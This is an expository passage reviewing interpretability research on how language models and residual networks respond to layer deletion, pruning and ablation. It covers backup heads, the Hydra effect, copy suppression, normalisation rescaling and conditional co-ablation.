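The derivative points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it encourages each module to push in the opposite direction. In all four networks, the modules did this on average, and the later modules did it most strongly. In the 110-layer design, the final modules mainly helped with borderline images, those whose classification would flip if a probability changed by less than 10%. When the network was about to misclassify one of these images, the next module often corrected the classification.

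This formula also shows why deletion experiments can't easily distinguish refinement from averaging. When every module makes a small change, the loss is approximately a sum of terms, one for each module. Deleting a module then removes roughly that module's term, much as it would if the modules were independent.

### The same experiment in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the deletion experiment on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, by replacing each layer in turn with one that passes its input through unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

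They also found the pattern that Jastrzębski and colleagues had found in image classifiers. At every layer, the update moved against the gradient at least 95% of the time, and the alignment was far stronger than chance would produce. But the cosine similarity, which would be −1 for an update pointing exactly against the gradient, never exceeded 0.05 in size. The square of the cosine gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient, which was therefore at most 0.25%. A layer could easily improve the prediction slightly while most of its update served another purpose, such as building features for later layers.

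In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Lad, Lee and colleagues extended the experiment to eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining. The middle layers were the most robust. Swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of their operations can happen in either order, although Lad and colleagues say this needs more experiments.

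*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?* proposes that language models work in four overlapping stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features that represent meaning. Later layers turn those features into predictions, and the last few sharpen the predictions by suppressing unlikely tokens. Several measurements besides the deletions support this. For example, a simple classifier is best at detecting whether two sentences use "bank" in the same sense when it is given activations from the middle layers, even though the model's next-token prediction is still vague there.

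The four stages limit how interchangeable layers are. Swapping two neighbouring layers usually keeps both within the same stage, so it doesn't test whether a layer from one stage could replace a layer from another. The 2016 shuffling experiment didn't test this either, because it exchanged only modules of matching dimensions.

Even 95% agreement means about five changed choices in every 100 tokens. In a summary, most of these might be harmless changes of wording, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

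### Averaging across depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) revisits the question of averaging or refinement by comparing three ways a model might use its layers. Each layer might build a new level of abstraction, take a small step along a smooth path, or add another noisy version of a similar computation, so that errors cancel in the sum.

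In Pythia-410m, the middle layers all turned the residual stream by similar, fairly small angles for 99.6% of tokens. They barely turned it for the rest, which appeared to be the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This counts against the idea that each layer builds a new level of abstraction. If it did, a deeper model would keep the early steps of a shallow one and add new steps after them.

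If a model's $\ell$ layers average out independent errors, the part of the loss that depends on depth should be proportional to $1/\ell$, because the variance of the average is proportional to $1/\ell$ and a small error raises the loss by roughly its square. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of language models of many sizes, and found that the depth-dependent part of the loss fell as $1/\ell^{1.2 \pm 0.3}$.

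That agrees with averaging, but a smooth path can produce the same law. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate a deeper one whose layers all made the same small change. The exponent was close to 1 early in training and later rose to 3. When the deeper network's layers made unrelated changes, the exponent was close to 1 whether that network's output probabilities were sharply peaked or spread out.

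The case for averaging in language models therefore depends heavily on the finding that neighbouring layers push the residual stream in mostly unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth path. But layers that write different features would do the same, so the results are better evidence that the middle layers make many small changes than that those changes are noisy copies of one another.

If averaging is the right account, the model averages over layers, so a 32-layer model has about 32 members to average instead of $2^{32}$. The account is also about models trained at different depths. The scaling law therefore doesn't directly predict the damage from deleting a layer, because a 31-layer model trained from scratch has weights suited to 31 layers, while a 32-layer model that has lost a layer does not.

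### The exceptional first layer

Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model that Lad and colleagues tested. Belrose and colleagues suggest that this is a general pattern, and write that the 2016 study by Veit and colleagues also found the first layer exceptionally important. But that study singles out only the downsampling modules. Greff and colleagues report larger losses for early layers in similar experiments, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found a critical first module in two of four image classifiers. The effect is far more consistent in language models than in image classifiers.

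Lad and colleagues think that the first layer extends the embedding, the lookup table that turns each token into a vector, by moving each vector into the form in which all later layers read the stream. The first layer's attention heads can also read earlier tokens, so Lad and colleagues are not strictly right that its output depends only on the current token. Other measurements support the main idea. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer of Pythia-410m turns the stream by nearly 90 degrees, compared with about 26 degrees for a typical middle layer.

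Without its first layer, a model spreads its probability thinly over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. The later layers may be unable to use their input, perhaps because it has lost information about the text or because the residual stream no longer has the form they need.

Mean ablation of the first layer, which replaces its output with the average output, would help to separate these explanations. If performance recovered, the collapse under zero ablation would mostly be breakage caused by losing that average. Lad and colleagues used zero ablation to make their deletions comparable with their swaps, so their results leave this question open.

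### Pruning the deeper layers

If most layers can be removed individually with little harm, a developer might delete many of them to make a model cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tried this on models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They found the block of consecutive layers whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, deleted it, and then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training.

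Researchers expected deep layers to be easier to delete than early ones. The final residual stream is a sum, and dropping a few of its many terms would hardly matter if they were independent, but every layer reads the sum of all the earlier ones. Deleting an early layer therefore changes the input to almost the whole network, while deleting a late one affects only the few layers after it. The results largely matched this expectation, except that the last layer was indispensable.

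Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed roughly flat as more layers were removed, then fell suddenly to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family.

A multiple-choice score can stay flat while a model gets steadily worse. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% and each of the three wrong ones 10% will still pick the right answer if damage changes these to 40% and 20%. Gromov and colleagues measured how well the healed models predicted ordinary text and found a slow, steady loss from the first deletions on, with no sudden drop at the point where MMLU collapsed.

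Gromov and colleagues also tried simply deleting the deepest layers, except the last one. Without healing, test scores fell quickly towards chance, but with healing this simple method did about as well as the more careful one. They infer that healing repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut, rather than teaching the model new facts. If so, much of the initial drop in scores came from that mismatch, and the deleted layers themselves contributed little to these tests. But a healed model has been retrained, just as an animal tested weeks after surgery has recovered, so the model's score is weak evidence of what each layer did before the cut.

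Gromov and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge. The shallow layers were clearly sufficient for MMLU after healing, but this doesn't show that the deep layers store no knowledge, since they might hold some of the same facts. Price and Friston raised the same problem about lesions in patients.

### Why mathematics breaks first

When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama-2-70B, its score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell with any amount of pruning, without the flat region seen on MMLU. They considered that deep layers might be needed for reasoning, or that small errors might build up when a model has to write out many steps before it answers.

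To test whether errors build up over written steps, they also had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Its scores again stayed flat over a range of pruning. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that requires no written steps, fell as soon as pruning began. Both results support the idea that deep layers matter for reasoning. The MMLU result is weaker evidence, though, because the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so pruning had much less room to lower the score.

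Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found stronger evidence against the build-up of errors as an explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of its answer. Deleting a single layer near the middle caused large drops in accuracy, even though there were no earlier answer tokens that could contain errors.

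Researchers have also deleted single layers from models in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and tested the models on mathematics, programming and summarising news articles. Some layers were dispensable for all three tasks. Deleting others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming but left the summaries largely intact. In Qwen, for example, deleting layer 23 led to many more unmatched brackets in the model's code.

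Removing deeper layers hurt arithmetic performance most in Qwen, while removing middle layers hurt it most in Llama, where some deep layers could be removed with little effect. This is evidence against a general rule that deep layers do the reasoning.

Calling a layer an arithmetic layer because deleting it ruins arithmetic repeats the mistake of the Donkey Kong transistor, since many untested tasks may need the same layer. The result is also only a single dissociation, so arithmetic may just be easier to disrupt than summarization, because a sum has one right answer and an article has many acceptable summaries.

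There is somewhat better evidence that calculation and fluent writing can fail separately. Qwen and Llama still wrote mostly fluent text after losing layers near those whose deletion hurt mathematics and code most. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral instead made its text much more repetitive, because the model rambled on after giving valid answers, without a corresponding fall in its scores. This resembles a double dissociation, although the two halves come from different models.

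Retraining restored some of the lost ability. Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers, then trained the damaged models on answers the intact versions had written. With a quarter of its layers gone, Llama recovered about 91% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required a written solution. In a more favourable test, they retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%. The retraining used modest resources, and the researchers don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

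### Do later layers respond?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, made the measurement that was missing in 2016. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems and recorded what every layer added to the residual stream. They then skipped one layer and recorded the additions again. For each later layer $l$, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert},$$

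where $c_l$ is the layer's normal contribution and $\bar{c}_l$ is its contribution after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer did exactly what it did before, and a value of 1 means that its contribution changed by as much as its own size.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers did, which shows that these layers build on one another rather than contributing independently. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but still changed the model's prediction of the current token. The second half therefore fits the ensemble interpretation much better, since its layers contribute largely separately to the same prediction.

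The researchers also skipped layers only for the earlier tokens and measured the effect only on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. The model seems to prepare information for later use in its first half, then use its second half mainly to predict the next token.

A likely reason for the weak influence of late layers is that the residual stream grows as layers add to it. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so a contribution of a given size makes less difference when the stream is large. Training could offset this by making late layers make larger contributions, but common training methods penalise large weights. Csordás and colleagues found that contributions, measured relative to the stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers.

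Csordás and colleagues found that nearly every layer matters for the current token, whereas Belrose and colleagues reported barely perceptible effects from deleting layers. Both results could be true of the same layer, because the studies used different measures as well as different models. Belrose and colleagues averaged over millions of tokens, while Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over the tokens in a few problems, because some layers might be needed only rarely. If a layer is essential for one token in 1,000, and deleting it raises the loss on that token by 5, the largest effect is 5. The average loss rises by only 0.005, which would be invisible on most graphs.

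*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids, instead of text. Skipping early layers usually changed later computation more than skipping late ones did. But models that do not generate their sequences one element at a time had a second region of low influence among the early layers, so residual connections alone do not guarantee that early layers have more influence than late ones.

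These measurements give the size of a later layer's response but not its direction. A large change could compensate for the skipped layer, as in the example of the modules that each cover half the remaining distance, or it could make the output worse. Small changes could also compensate if enough layers make them. If 20 later layers each wrote as much as the skipped layer, and each shifted its output by 5% in the helpful direction, the shifts would add up to the skipped layer's full contribution.

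## Self-repair after ablation in language models

Other experiments have measured whether later components compensate for an ablation. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair in a language model. They knocked out the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in the name task, and the model barely got worse at it.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

A model can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, dropping the one that appears twice (John), and outputting the one that remains (Mary). Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps, starting at the output and working backwards. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence but lets the change spread only along chosen routes. If those routes reach the logits without passing through another head, the resulting change in the logits is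 close to the head's direct effect.

Their search led to the circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads mark John as repeated, and others use that mark to steer attention away from John. Three heads called name movers then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. They put 59% of their attention on Mary on average, but they can copy other names too. In a simulation where a name mover attended only to one name, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, also attend to Mary but lower the name's logit.

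Most kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, so the researchers knocked out all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. This lowered the logit difference by only 5%. When they remeasured direct effects in the damaged model, heads that had barely mattered before were now the main contributors. They called eight of these backup name movers, using a cutoff they admit was arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two attended mainly to John.

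After the knockout, the negative name movers also suppressed "Mary" less, and one even began to promote it. The drop was only 5% because some heads promoted the right answer more and others suppressed it less.

### The Hydra effect

The behaviour might have been specific to one task in one small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (answer: "baseball"). They knocked out one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, using resample ablation with 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the model's original top answer minus the average logit, so that a uniform shift in all logits would not count.

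In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They concede the name is not quite accurate, because the compensation is usually incomplete.

MLP layers responded differently. Many of them had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering erasure. They use two toy models to show that erasure and replacement can both hide a component's direct effect. In each, the output is

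$$y = x + f(x,u),$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ is a component that normally equals $u$, and $f$ is a later component. Ablation sets $x$ to 0. In the erasure model, $f = -x$. In the replacement model, $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$, and $u$ otherwise. If the input is 2, the results are as follows.

| Toy model | Experiment | $x$ | $f$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
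| Erasure | $x$ ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacement | $x$ ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both models, $x$ has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0. McGrath and colleagues reserve the term self-repair for replacement, but the measure that Rushing and Nanda use gives 2 for both models. Only the replacement model had a nonzero output to preserve. The erasure model's output was 0 before and after the ablation, so the null result correctly shows that $x$ made no difference to it.

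The two models also require different information. An MLP can erase $x$ by reading it from the residual stream and writing its opposite. A replacement has to recover $u$ after $x$ is gone, so $u$ must still be available from another source. In the name task, $u$ is still available because ablating the name movers does not remove "Mary" from the sentence.

To measure compensation in Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation and added up the changes. For an ablation of attention layer $m$ in a model with $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

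$$CE = \sum_{l=m+1}^{L} \Delta DE(a^l) + \sum_{l=m}^{L} \Delta DE(m^l),$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of attention layer $l$ and MLP layer $l$, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in direct effect. The MLP sum starts at layer $m$ itself because each MLP comes after the attention heads of its own layer. Suppose a later attention layer goes from adding 0.5 to adding 1.5, and a later MLP goes from −1 to −0.6. The compensatory effect is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which combines replacement and reduced erasure in a single number.

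Ablating early layers had large total effects even though these layers had almost no direct effect, presumably because later layers depended on them. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond. Compensation was clearest in the layers between these two groups. At layer 23, the compensatory effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed from prompt to prompt.

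This figure describes how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. If later layers always made up half of a layer's direct effect, the direct effect would explain all the variance in the response, but half the loss would remain. At every layer past the 13th, the response was on average smaller than the direct effect. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. In a simple ablation experiment, a middle layer that contributed 1 unit to the logit would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3.

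The source of the compensation also changed with depth, with attention layers contributing more after early ablations and MLPs more after later ones. At layer 23, almost the entire response came from reduced erasure. The 92% therefore comes from ablating a layer whose function hardly any other attention layer took over.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, because ablating an entire layer is a drastic change and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training data. They used resample ablation with unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama.

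A head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. To avoid measuring mostly noise, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. Later components compensated for the loss of many heads, especially heads in the later layers.

They called this self-repair imperfect because ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit somewhat on average, and noisy because the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated and did better without a head that had been helping. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these showed no clear relation to the damage from ablating it.

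Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues have since argued that it does, and that ablation merely releases opposition that was already there. Their evidence comes mostly from true-or-false questions, so it covers much less text than Rushing and Nanda's.

Imperfect self-repair makes circuit research easier than complete self-repair would. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose much of its apparent effect and still stand out. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline heads, which they may include or leave out depending on how much the rest of the model compensates for each one.

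### Repair by rescaling

Some of the heads that showed self-repair were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Each layer of this model runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no later head or MLP could respond to the ablation. That leaves only the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before the model computes the logits.

A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ is the factor afterwards, Rushing and Nanda show that a last-layer head's ablation changes the logit by

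$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Without rescaling, ablating the head would lower the logit to 9.5. Rescaling raises this to 9.69, so the logit falls by only 0.31 and self-repair is 0.19, even though no other component has compensated for the head.

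Much of this repair disappears when we measure the gap between two answers' logits instead. Suppose a competing token has a logit of 8, and the head does not affect it directly. The ablation alone narrows the correct token's lead from 2 to 1.5. Rescaling raises the competing token's logit too, to 8.16, so the lead recovers only to 1.53. Tracking a single logit will therefore show more repair from rescaling than tracking a logit difference, as Wang and colleagues did.

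The amount of rescaling also depends on the ablation method. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the normalisation factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's contribution to that logit had been positive.

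Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication. The raw percentages were often extreme, so they used only the tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. In places they also describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair is 0.6, rescaling that restores 0.3 accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

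Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Their experiment differed from the one behind the earlier estimate, so the two results don't contradict each other. They replaced the activity of one or two neurons on a true statement with the same neurons' activity on a matching false statement, or the reverse, and this does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

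### Components that stop opposing an answer

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the remaining self-repair to individual MLP neurons, through a mechanism they call anti-erasure. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the early component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1, and the measured self-repair is 0.7.

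To find such neurons, they ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that MLP compensated most. For each token, they picked the neuron that compensated most. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards.

A few neurons can contribute substantially to self-repair. In Llama-7B, the last MLP has 11,008 neurons, but the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. The most helpful neurons varied across tokens. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

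These results probably make anti-erasure look stronger and more concentrated than it is. When thousands of neurons each change a little, the one that changes most in the helpful direction will look important even if the changes are random, and it is more likely to have started out negative. Rushing and Nanda note that about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed slightly and that many of these changes cancelled out. Ablating heads with no direct effect on the answer would show how much apparent anti-erasure comes from selection alone.

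The evidence for the same mechanism is stronger in attention heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what L10H7, one of the two negative name movers, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components of GPT-2 small predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

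They tested this account by removing everything from the head's output except copy suppression. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. The head's weights also fit the account: for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a token that the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. L10H7 therefore has a general function, and "negative name mover" describes only how that function appears on one task, much as "Donkey Kong transistor" describes part of an adder only by the one game that depends on it.

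Copy suppression explains why the negative heads have less effect when the name movers are ablated. The negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers predict it, so without that prediction they attend to the name less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues calculated each component's share of self-repair by dividing the change in its contribution by the sum of the changes in all later components' contributions. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

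Backup heads respond in the opposite way, as the table shows.

| Type of head | While the name movers predict Mary | After the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends strongly to Mary and lowers her logit | Attends less and lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends weakly to Mary | Attends more and raises her logit |

It is less clear what holds the backup heads back. McDougall and colleagues edited the signal reaching these heads and found that the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit had little influence on most of them. Something else in the name movers' output must matter, but they did not identify it.

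Compensation can also preserve the suppression of a token. Once L10H7 has suppressed the token, the other negative head, L11H10, has less left to suppress. Ablating L10H7 therefore often makes L11H10 suppress the token more. An experimenter who ablated only L10H7 would underestimate how strongly the intact model suppresses repeated words.

### Why a network would compensate for damage it never suffered

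Training adjusts a network to predict well with all its parts in place, so backups for parts that never fail would seem to waste parameters.

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A network trained this way might learn backups for missing signals. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, and without the related method of skipping whole layers at random, and the model still compensated. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that dropout isn't necessary, but dropout could still strengthen compensation in models trained with it. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. The two families also differ in other ways. For instance, Pythia, unlike GPT-2, uses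 separate matrices to read tokens in and to produce logits.

McGrath and colleagues suggested "natural dropout" as an alternative. If training occasionally breaks a component, a network that can work without it will do better until the component recovers. They stress that this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by following a model through training and checking whether the components that fail most often end up with the strongest backups.

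A network can tolerate some kinds of damage, such as corrupted input, without having been trained on it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers with no MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences. When they then corrupted 40% of the numbers, a ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly half the time.

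To see how the model recovered, they restored activations from the intact sequence at different positions. In the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions mattered more, and in the last layers almost nothing mattered except the position of the prediction. The model seems to have used the numbers that were still intact.

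Garg and Beck describe this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A long sequence with a constant step repeats the same rule many times, so losing some of the numbers need not lose the rule. The network may be doing its usual computation on the remaining numbers, with no component taking over from another. They also found that disabling all eight heads in one layer did little harm on average across layers. If one layer out of ten were indispensable, this average could largely hide it.

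Their fine-tuning experiment bears more directly on dropout. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the model got half its answers right even with 90% of the numbers corrupted, and its accuracy on intact sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. So the model can tolerate some corrupted input without training on it, but such training greatly increases its tolerance. Similarly, models may tolerate some ablation without dropout and much more with it, though nobody has shown this by training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

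Some self-repair can be explained without assuming that the model learned to compensate for damage. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. Copy suppression is useful in the intact network because training heavily penalises a model that is too confident in a repeated word when that word is wrong. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues are not sure that this is why such heads form, and they also suggest that the heads may correct crude copying by earlier layers. On either account, training rewards the suppression, and the repair after an ablation is a side effect.

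This does not explain the backup heads, which add support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda suggested explaining these with iterative inference, the idea from residual networks that each layer improves on a shared estimate. Suppose several heads can move a name to the output. The first to receive the signal that a name is needed moves it and, in effect, cancels the signal. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal stays in the residual stream and a later head responds to it. The later head is then an ordinary name-moving head that usually comes after the signal has been cancelled, rather than a dedicated backup.

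Two observations support this. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been ablated, so researchers first drew too sharp a distinction between them and the name movers. The backup heads also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, giving them that input is equivalent to removing every component in between, so it carries the usual risk of putting the network in an unnatural state.

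Rushing and Nanda also added some heads' own output to their input. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, as if adjusting for what was already present, and the reduction grew with the amount added. But other heads contributed more, which iterative inference does not obviously predict.

The researchers also give evidence against the idea. Self-repair does not seem to occur for heads that attend to the previous token or for induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The name circuit also does not look like a series of similar attempts at one task, since its heads perform different steps in a fixed order. Iterative inference may therefore better describe the last steps of a computation, where several heads can write the same answer, than the earlier steps.

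*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) complicates the picture of steady refinement, in which every layer moves the estimate a little closer to the same target and the layers' outputs should mostly point in similar directions. The paper compares the outputs of neighbouring layers during ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, while the outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

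A cosine of −0.2 is a modest reversal overall, but the effect varies by direction. When Patrawala and colleagues split a layer's output into separate directions, they found that the next layer fully cancelled some of the strongest ones and reinforced others. They suggest, but did not directly test, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones.

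The correction develops during ordinary training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21% and kept growing. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because their designs include dropout. If so, dropout discourages one source of compensation, whereas Wang and colleagues had proposed that dropout encourages compensation. The correction also cannot explain the backup heads they found in GPT-2, since that model lacks it.

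Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up or down before the next layer read it. Doubling the output made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, especially in early layers. The response changed almost in proportion to the scaling, so a simple fixed rule could produce both effects. Suppose the first layer writes 1 in some direction and the next writes 0.3 minus half of what it reads there. In the intact model, the next layer writes −0.2 and opposes the first. After the first layer is ablated, the same rule makes the next layer write 0.3, so it looks like a backup. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the same-direction output may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

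## Do backup components switch on, or were they already active?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much self-repair comes from components that follow the same rule before and after an ablation. Gong and colleagues look for dormant backups, which matter little until the primary components fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components were already coupled to the primary ones, and that ablation only reveals the coupling. The answer affects how researchers should map circuits, because a standing coupling leaves traces in the intact model, whereas a dormant backup might appear only after the right knockout.

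### Measuring each head twice

The method of Gong and colleagues, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ of primary components that the researcher supplies. It measures the effect of ablating every other component twice, once with $S$ present and once with $S$ removed, and ranks the components by how much the effect grew. If $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when component $u$ is ablated in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when $u$ is ablated after $S$, the score is

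$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the size of a change in the logits, averaged over prompts. For one prompt, the size is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

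In the earlier two-component network, ablating B changes the output by 0 while A is present and by 2 once A is gone, so B gets a positive score. Ablating the irrelevant component N changes nothing in either condition, so N gets 0. A component that is equally important in both conditions also gets 0, because the score counts only increases in importance after A is removed.

The proof that intact-state measurements can miss a dormant backup uses a very simple network. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are removed, and let $b$ be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. The output is

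$$q + (1-q)\,b.$$

When $q$ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of $b$, so ablating the backup or slightly changing its activation has no effect on the output. The same is true of an irrelevant component whose activation is also 1. When $q$ is 0, the output equals $b$, so ablating the backup changes the output from 1 to 0.

The backup in this proof has an activation of 1 throughout, and only the output's dependence on it changes. If $q$ could fall gradually from 1, the effect of ablating the backup would be $1-q$, which rises linearly from zero. A component can therefore be perfectly dormant, in the sense that ablating it has no effect, and still follow a fixed, linear rule.

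The change in a component's effect is also an exact sum of interactions, which only joint knockouts reveal. For two components, the interaction is the joint effect minus both single effects. For a larger set, it is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the interactions within every smaller subset. With three primary heads, numbered 1 to 3, removing them changes the effect of ablating $u$ by

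$$I_{u1} + I_{u2} + I_{u3} + I_{u12} + I_{u13} + I_{u23} + I_{u123},$$

where each $I$ is the interaction of the heads named in its subscript. Conditional co-ablation measures the total without measuring the terms. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 283 evaluations of the model, while measuring only the pairs would take 567. But the total doesn't reveal which primary head a backup replaces, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

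### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 small. They zero-ablated the three name movers and checked the method's results against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The table shows how much each group of heads directly contributed to the logit difference.

| | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
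| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The eight known backups tripled their contribution, but the other 133 heads together changed by just as much, from opposing the right name to supporting it. The backups therefore account for only about half of the total increase. Some of the change in the other heads probably comes from weaker suppression by the negative name movers.

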